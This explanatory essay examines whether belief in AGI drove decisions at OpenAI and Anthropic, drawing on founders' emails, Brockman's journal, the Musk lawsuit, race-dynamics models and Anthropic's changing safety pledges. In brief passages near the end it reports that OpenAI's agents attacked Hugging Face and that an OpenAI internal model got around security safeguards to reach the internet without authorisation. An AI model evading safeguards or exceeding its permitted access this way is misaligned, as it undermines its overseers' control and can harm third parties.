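By the summer of 2017 the founders believed they needed far more money. Sutskever explained why in a July email to Musk and Brockman. AI breakthroughs, he wrote, had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose the thread of longer experiments. The amount of computing a laboratory could do in that time therefore limited what it could discover. Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. In as little as four years, he wrote, a laboratory with the right algorithm that ran experiments overnight would have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI".

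This forecast was too optimistic, but it was an argument from evidence. If AGI depended on hardware, OpenAI had to raise large amounts of capital, and donors were unlikely to supply it. Belief in AGI thus gave the founders a reason to want a company that could take investors' money a year and a half before they created one, but so did ordinary ambition.

In August an OpenAI program beat a professional player at the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step. He wanted 50 to 60% of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected his influence to fall to about 25% as the board grew to 16 people. OpenAI later pointed out that on 15 September he had registered a for-profit company as OpenAI's proposed new structure.

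Five days later, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that he had worried about Hassabis creating one. They argued that it would be a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They wrote that he had told them he did not want to control AGI, but had shown during the negotiation that "absolute control is extremely important to you".

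They were nearly as hard on themselves. They said they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and had not pushed Musk on control because they thought their shares were good enough. They had not seriously considered the consequences of success because these seemed too "hubristic". Two people who sincerely believed in AGI appear to have bargained for weeks as though they were founding an ordinary software company, without their belief influencing the negotiation until somebody brought it up.

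When Sutskever and Brockman did bring it up, Musk replied within ten minutes that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He had provided about 70% of its cash. They told him they would continue with the nonprofit, in which they owned no shares. Had they cared only about money, a minority stake in a company run by Musk would have been worth more to them at that point. This is the best example in the OpenAI records of belief causing a decision, although they also had a more ordinary reason to resist, since many people would not want to work under Musk's absolute control.

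Musk's demand is harder to explain by his beliefs. Someone who fears that one person will control AGI should also worry about controlling it himself, unless he assumes that he is the exception. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman testified that when they discussed succession, Musk said that maybe he should pass control to his children. Altman was a defendant when he said this, but Musk's own emails also show that he wanted control. He has wanted control of his car and rocket companies too, so he seems to have used the danger of AGI to rationalise something he usually wants.

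Sutskever and Brockman also had questions for Altman, whom they had known for years. They didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?" Altman replied to the group in one line that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He told Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, that he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman and had found their messages childish at times. Since his co-founders could not work out what he wanted after two years of building a laboratory with him, outsiders are unlikely to work it out from his blog.

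### What Brockman wrote to himself

Of these records, Brockman's journal comes closest to one written without an audience in mind. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court what audience he had written for, he said "Myself". Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Brockman has kept a journal since 2010 and types into it when he has a decision to make. Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages.

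The most quoted entry describes what Brockman later called a fork in the road, where OpenAI could accept Musk's control or raise capital without him. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," he wrote. He asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and then wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Fortune (2026), he thought Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates the entry to August 2018. Fortune and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) date it to 2017, which must be right because Musk had left OpenAI's board by February 2018.

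Brockman said in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered". He now owns a stake worth almost $30 billion, though he invested nothing. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him why he had not given $29 billion of it to OpenAI's nonprofit. According to Sherwood News, Brockman wavered and then said that he had asked Altman how to donate, and that Altman had promised to get back to him.

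These answers show that Brockman wanted both to keep AGI out of one man's hands and to keep a bigger share of the company. In 2017 both goals gave him a reason to get away from Musk, so we can learn little from his choice about which mattered more, and he may not have known himself. The answers don't show that the mission was a pretence. The same journal is full of worry about whether he was treating Musk honestly and whether OpenAI could still succeed.

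OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal misleadingly, and in January 2026 it published longer passages in *The truth Elon left out*. Much of the argument is about a "b-corp", the founders' term for a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

| What Musk's lawyers quoted | What else is in Brockman's notes | What the longer text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Musk insisted that OpenAI stay an "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" | Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is a b-corp or an ordinary company | Musk was himself planning to move beyond a pure nonprofit |
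| "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" | Earlier that day Sutskever said he "can be made happy in the non-profit world" | The two men had a preference, and had not settled on a plan |
| "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape" | Brockman was looking for something true to tell Musk |
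| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | Musk had just encouraged them to try raising money, and Brockman thought the meeting could not have gone better | Brockman was stating a moral limit, not confessing to a theft |

The longer passages help OpenAI most on the first point, since Musk clearly did want a for-profit company in 2017. On other points, they both help and hurt OpenAI. One line that OpenAI chose to publish, "the true answer is that we want him out", is at least as damaging as anything in the excerpts. OpenAI was also selective, omitting the entry about the billion dollars from its post.

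In the same pages, Brockman comes very close to testing Musk's belief in AGI. Zilis had asked Brockman how he would raise billions for a nonprofit, and Brockman recorded in his notes of their talk that Musk would not risk his personal money or "give up on mars". He then wondered, if Musk "really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first" and change everything, "then why not?"

Musk was saving for a city on Mars. According to OpenAI, he told the others that he wanted $80 billion for it and needed a majority of OpenAI's shares partly for that reason. If this is accurate, he hoped to use money from AGI to fund the city. Someone who thought that AGI mattered more than anything else and was about to arrive would have spent the Mars savings on AGI instead. In December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI had no chance against Google without a dramatic change, that it needed "billions per year immediately or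 forget it", and that humanity's future was unfortunately in someone else's hands, but he did not offer to provide the money himself.

Musk's reluctance to pay for OpenAI has several possible explanations. Most of his wealth was in Tesla and SpaceX shares, and Tesla was struggling to increase production of its Model 3 car. He may have thought that a second home for humanity on Mars was worth having if AI went wrong on Earth, although a superintelligence could presumably get there too. He might also have considered OpenAI a bad investment whoever paid for it. In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, told him that OpenAI could not raise enough to compete and should attach itself to Tesla as a "cash cow". Musk agreed, and OpenAI refused. His reluctance to pay therefore doesn't prove that he disbelieved in AGI, but it suggests that his belief was weaker than his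 language suggested, or that he would only pay for an AGI project he controlled.

Brockman and Sutskever faced a smaller version of the same test in November 2017, when they ranked their options. They put a b-corp with suitable limits on control first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something of their own third. They also preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla, where they could have expected shares and a rich parent company. In that choice they valued independence over money, though it isn't clear whether they did so for humanity's sake or their own. They didn't need capital urgently either, since Brockman thought $150 million was the most they could use in 2018. They wanted a for-profit company because of the computers they expected to need later, and the billion dollars was an additional attraction.

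### Microsoft's money and the AGI clause

Microsoft had business reasons to be interested in OpenAI that didn't depend on believing in AGI. In 2016 it offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Its draft terms listed its business goals as speeding up deep learning on its cloud service, attracting new developers and getting publicity. The terms would also have required OpenAI to "evangelize" for Microsoft's products. Musk said that the terms made him feel "nauseous" and that it would be worth more than $50 million "not to seem like Microsoft's marketing bitch". Microsoft dropped the requirement to evangelize.

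In January 2018, the month before Musk left the board, OpenAI was considering selling a cryptocurrency to raise much larger sums. Some of its safety staff were worried, and Musk decided the sale would destroy the company's credibility. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Fortune explains that Microsoft and other backers would not simply donate billions of dollars.

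In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates about OpenAI. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted that he had dismissed the AI labs while they competed at games, but changed his mind when they used the same computing systems to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He then looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google and became very worried. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month, and its total investment reached $13 billion by 2023.

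Scott's reasons combined rivalry and shared evidence. He saw results, concluded that a competitor had an advantage, and recommended buying access to a laboratory that could help Microsoft catch up. His recommendation hardly depended on whether AI systems would ever match the human mind. OpenAI's convictions still had an indirect effect, because they had led the company to build at a scale that Microsoft had not attempted.

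The contract did take AGI seriously, at least on paper. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached it. An investor that expected AGI soon would be reluctant to accept these terms, since it would lose its rights just as they became most valuable. Microsoft presumably thought that AGI was far away or that it could renegotiate, which it later did. The $100 billion profit condition, which The Decoder reported, made it much harder for OpenAI's board to end the licence by declaring AGI. Under a new agreement in October 2025, an independent panel would have to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if they reached AGI. As AGI came to look more likely, Microsoft did more to secure a share of it, as a company that follows the evidence would.

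OpenAI's side of the bargain reflects less well on the believers, because its main safeguards for the mission, the profit cap and the AGI clause, cost very little in 2019. A cap of 100 times the original investment would limit returns only if the company became extremely successful, so it made no difference to an investor who expected to triple their money. Zilis had reported in 2018 that large corporations were willing to accept an even lower cap "just for access reasons". OpenAI removed the cap and weakened the clause in 2025, when success on that scale had become imaginable and the safeguards might soon have cost investors money.

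This pattern is easier to explain if OpenAI's leaders used the mission to rationalise their decisions than if their belief in it caused those decisions. OpenAI can reply that the mission needed capital, which investors would not provide on the old terms, and that the nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion. That may well be correct, but the same argument would justify almost any concession to investors, so it is a poor guide to whether OpenAI's leaders would ever refuse one.

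Personal greed is a weak explanation for Altman's decisions. When Musk complained in 2022 that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch", Altman conceded that "this feels bad" but replied that he had no shares and never had. Power, fame and conviction remain possible motives, and nobody has found a document that shows how much each one mattered. Altman testified that he was enthusiastic about the for-profit company's growth because it had made the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world, The Mendocino Voice reported. Brockman had more obvious conflicts of interest. He acknowledged in court that he had benefited financially from OpenAI's deals with Cerebras and CoreWeave, two computing companies in which he held stakes, and that he had taken part in discussions of those deals.

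### The board fires Altman

As a further safeguard, OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, and most directors could not own a stake in the company. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". He returned five days later with a board that was friendlier to him.

The 2026 testimony is mostly about trust, although many people assumed when the board fired Altman that the directors were frightened of AGI and that he was moving too fast for them. The Ringer (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a director, as saying that Altman had a habit of "putting words in other people's mouths" to steer them. Another director, Tasha McCauley, said that he had presided over "a toxic culture of lying". Sutskever, who was also on the board, had written a long memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of persistent dishonesty.

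Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, and directors who thought that OpenAI might build something catastrophic had a special reason to insist on accurate information from its chief executive. They also had no shares to protect. Their beliefs are therefore a reasonable explanation of the firing, although the belief involved was less that AGI was near than that they could not oversee Altman. The second belief would have been enough, since a board can fire a dishonest chief executive at any company.

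The employees' response is more ambiguous. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it too, days after voting to remove Altman. Many employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion and would probably have collapsed without Altman. Employees could have signed for the money, out of loyalty to him, or because they thought OpenAI's destruction would leave AGI to Google.

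During the crisis, OpenAI also came unexpectedly close to keeping its charter's promise to help a rival. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that Anthropic had proposed merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership. He said he was very unhappy with the idea, while other directors were more open to it. The merger did not happen. Even Sutskever, who had led the chants about AGI, did not want to hand the project to former colleagues known for their caution, so people at OpenAI probably believed more strongly that they should build AGI themselves than that somebody careful should build it.

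The founders had designed the board so that people with no financial interest could overrule everyone else. But the directors had nothing to govern without staff, computers and money, and Altman's supporters could take all three to Microsoft. The safeguard reflected a real belief about AGI in 2019, but by 2023 too few of the people it was meant to restrain would accept it.

### The verdict

In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent most of Musk's case to trial, including his fraud claims, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). She quoted Brockman's journal in her order. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury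 dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal and called the judge a "terrible activist Oakland judge", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

The legal ground was the statute of limitations. Musk had three years to sue after learning of the conduct he complained about, and the jury concluded that he had known for longer. The emails support this conclusion. Altman sent Musk a draft of the capped-profit announcement in March 2019, five years before the lawsuit. Five days later, after the announcement, Musk asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit company. Musk did not object to the company's existence in the released emails from that month.

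Fortune (2026) stresses that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* lists other questions the jury did not decide, such as whether Microsoft had assisted a breach and whether Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business. The verdict therefore does not show whether Altman and Brockman betrayed the mission.

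A ruling on the merits might not have settled the founders' motives either. The jury would mainly have decided whether OpenAI held Musk's donations in trust for a charitable purpose and then broke that trust. A founder could break the trust while sincerely believing that the charity would fail without investors, or respect its every term out of fear of being sued. The fraud claim would have come closer to settling motive because it depended on whether the founders lied to Musk when he gave the money, but the jury's verdict did not cover it.

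Musk's motives are equally unclear. He asked for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him, which suggests he was acting on principle. But he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company, which would have crippled the main competitor of his own company, xAI. He testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

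## Companies founded to build AI safely before others do

Musk is one of several AI leaders who feared what an AI company might do and responded by starting another one. Altman proposed OpenAI in 2015 so that Google would not be first. Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each added a competitor to a race they considered dangerous. There is a serious argument for doing this, although it looks like a contradiction.

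### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument for founding these companies is that somebody will build AGI whatever any one person does, and a careful builder at the front of the field makes the outcome less dangerous, so a person who is worried about AI should build it.

Some evidence supports the first premise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. One person staying out will not stop them all. But very few of the 72 could ever afford to train a frontier model, and one company more or less makes a bigger difference when only a handful matter. Founders who act on the premise also make it more true for later founders.

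The second premise depends on numbers that nobody knows, but an invented example shows how they interact. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if a rival builds AGI first and 10% if you do. If you enter the race, you have a one-in-four chance of finishing first. Entering therefore cuts the total risk from 20% to 17.5%, which is three quarters of 20% plus one quarter of 10%.

Now suppose that your entry makes everyone hurry and adds 3 percentage points to every company's risk, including yours. The total risk is then three quarters of 23% plus one quarter of 13%, or 20.5%, so your entry has done harm. In general, entering helps only if your chance of winning, multiplied by how much safer you are than your rivals, is greater than the risk you add by speeding up the race. In this example, entering helps only if it adds less than 2.5 points.

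Founders also have to estimate how careful they will be, and most probably overrate their own caution. If a founder's true risk is 18% rather than 10%, entering gains only half a percentage point, even if it doesn't speed anyone up.

A company can also help even if it has no chance of finishing first. If its rivals copy its safety methods and this lowers their risk by 4 points, while its entry still adds 3, the total risk falls to 19%. This version of the argument depends on rivals copying the company, so it would be a good reason to found a company that publishes its safety research, but not a secretive one.

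None of these calculations includes what else the founder could do. Someone able to start a frontier lab could probably also campaign effectively for regulation, so the argument holds only if building is better than both campaigning and doing nothing.

### How a race affects cautious teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

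Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating an equally safe rival rather than losing to it is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n evenly matched teams, it wins one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or don't cut at all if that number is 1 or more.

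The model gives these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities public | Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | Enmity 0.5, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

Every team in the model runs these risks even though it wants to avoid disaster. Adding a third team raises the risk of disaster in every column. More teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

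Enmity is partly a belief about one's rivals, and people who found AI companies out of fear tend to have a low opinion of their competitors. Musk thought that a DeepMind victory would be terrible. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In this model, the conviction that "we" should build AI makes the race more dangerous because it increases enmity, even if the conviction is sincere.

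When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, so it can be more careful the further ahead it is. A cautious company therefore has a reason to want a large lead, but its rivals can reason the same way.

All the teams in the model have the same values and none is unusually careful, so it leaves out a difference between developers that matters to Anthropic's case. It also assumes that safety always slows development, though some customers will pay more for a reliable product.

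Experimental evidence supports part of the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The stakes in a laboratory game are tiny, but the result suggests that developers who are ahead will be more cautious than those behind, whatever they believe.

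The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), dispute the idea that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. They argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so it is not in the racer's own interest.

### Anthropic's reasons for existing

Amodei began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to find treatments for diseases. His father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the size of the risk from AI depended on the choices of the people building it, and that a company making good choices could reduce the risk from everyone's models.

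Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Anthropic's official argument is therefore about influencing other companies. For example, Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits do this.

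Amodei is not a neutral source on Anthropic's influence, but there is independent evidence of it. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 that tied its precautions to how dangerous its models became. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

Amodei also admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead "accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is then running two races at once and drawing others into both. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can have some of this influence without leading. This strengthens Mowshowitz's objection, because Anthropic could have kept some of its influence from second place while speeding up the field less.

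Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. By waiting, Anthropic may have given up the chance to have the first hugely popular chatbot, although nobody knew then how popular chatbots would be.

Anthropic published its founding beliefs in *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023. The company said that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and might begin within a decade, and it was not confident that this would go well. It acknowledged that almost everyone who has said such things about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so". Publishing the essay required no sacrifice and probably helped with hiring. The researcher Andy Matuschak, in his notes on *Anthropic*, found it unpersuasive because it hardly discussed incentives.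 He thought the founders, funders and employees would face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim to be able to resist it needed a long defence.

Anthropic has accelerated AI development. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that its leaders had repeatedly given early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. In 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as advancing the frontier. If the post is right about those assurances, they helped Anthropic raise money from people who worried about AI, and abandoning them later helped it sell models.

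### The promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also promised to pause the development and deployment of more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and removed this commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years and wanted to keep what had worked. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with rules for outside review. One of its two appendices covers "commitments related to competitors". According to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the argument for the change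 is that a company that paused alone would fall behind other developers and do little to reduce the overall risk.

This follows from the argument for founding Anthropic. In the invented example, the risk rises from 17.5% back to 20% if the careful company pauses and drops out. But Anthropic already knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The argument for starting the company could always have justified breaking the promise, so the promise depended on the company's willingness to ignore its own reasoning.

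Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making the promise, because the models of 2023 were far below the levels that might have triggered a pause. The promise also attracted staff and customers who cared about safety. Removing it was profitable, since Anthropic no longer faced a possible pause just as AI was becoming much more capable. OpenAI's profit cap had a similar history. Between making the promise and removing it, Anthropic did have to pay for safeguards and security under the policy, and the new risk reports also take work.

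Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The Center for AI Safety warns of a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages still looser commitments. Teams in the race model also cut their safety in response to one another.

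### Holding back Mythos and refusing the Pentagon

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it was so good at hacking. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

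The restriction cost Anthropic sales of its best model while competitors were selling theirs. The loss was limited because in June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction was also good publicity, since a company's reluctance to sell a model suggests that the model is powerful. An executive who cared only about profit might have imposed the same restriction to avoid blame for a serious attack.

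The dispute with the Pentagon was more expensive. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

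Refusing the government's terms is the clearest costly act in Anthropic's history. A company that wanted only money could have accepted them, as its competitors had strong reason to do. But Anthropic was not refusing all military work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* describes it as one of several companies that had once banned military uses and then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The refusal is also poor evidence about belief in AGI, since people who think AGI is a fantasy can object to mass surveillance just as strongly.

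### Amodei asks everyone to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, borrowing the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter by AI company employees. An Anthropic employee had quit over safety a few days earlier, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

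He still thought that the 2023 proposals to pause had made "little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026, he thought, there was plenty to study, so an extra year or two would be useful.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which has the small downside that evaluators may find embarrassing things. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".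 Because the slowdown was designed to leave Anthropic no worse off relative to competitors, his proposing it is weak evidence about his convictions.

An agreed slowdown in AI development might be profitable for Anthropic. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place benefits if everyone agrees to hold their positions. But if AI was speeding up AI research, the company with the best models might have expected its lead to grow, in which case it would have had the most to lose from a slowdown.

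David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former adviser on AI, asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He wanted them to slow down without asking for anything in return, and he preferred product liability to a system of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). His challenge is fair, but a company that slowed down alone would face the problem Anthropic had cited in February.

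At the end of November Amodei accepted part of it. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. It moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities. It had moved dozens earlier. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. These details come from Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and from Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026).

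Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, Anthropic made a large sacrifice when it gave up part of its lead through the delay and the work of some of its best people through the transfers. The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts it with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommended and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competition. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He calculated that if it took six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability, the waits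 would add up to only 84 days.

Investors did not seem to think the measures would hurt the company. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. The company had sold shares at $83 in its public offering, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, so the 8% rise was worth roughly $130 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, but an act that makes a company's owners richer is weak evidence of sacrifice. Amodei presumably didn't know how the market would react, so the delay is still some evidence that he was willing to make one.

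In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic had no such incident, according to Amodei, so its delay is somewhat better evidence of conviction. But two companies with different cultures made similar decisions within about three months, which suggests that both were responding to what the models could do.

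Economic theory predicts something similar. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden, which supports Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once and cannot respond if a rival speeds up.

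Amodei's central belief, that AI will be enormously powerful and could be catastrophic, hardly changed between 2021 and 2026. It led him to found Anthropic, which sped up the AI race. Anthropic later used its reasoning about competitors to justify dropping a promise to pause, and nine months after that, Amodei held back its next model. His central belief alone would not have been enough to predict these decisions. We would also have needed to know what he thought about Anthropic's rivals, how far ahead the company was and what its latest models had done.

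### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei also proposed a federal law in November. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their release or further training. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and companies would have to wait before using new models to help build their successors. A company could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching progress in safety.

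Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, usually by making it harder for smaller companies to compete. In October he had complained more specifically about a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Sacks thought some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected this limit to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

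The complaint about the limit is fair because computing gets cheaper, so a fixed limit will cover more companies every year. But it doesn't show that Amodei wants to keep competitors out. His November proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would bind Anthropic first. He also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with the new rules. A company seeking protection from regulation would normally ask for the opposite on both.

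Asking for a law is still much easier than obeying one. If Congress passes rules with long waiting periods and Anthropic still supports them once they cost it money, that will be much better evidence of its sincerity. Sacks also has an interest in the outcome, since venture capitalists profit from start-ups that such rules might burden.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

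*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. They include Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc. Soares wants companies to stop building superintelligence and Verdon wants them to go faster, so they agree more about Anthropic's honesty than about what it should do. Some signatories also work in the industry, including the chief science officer of Hugging Face and a co-founder of xAI. The offering raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, so the statement evidently did not deter many investors.

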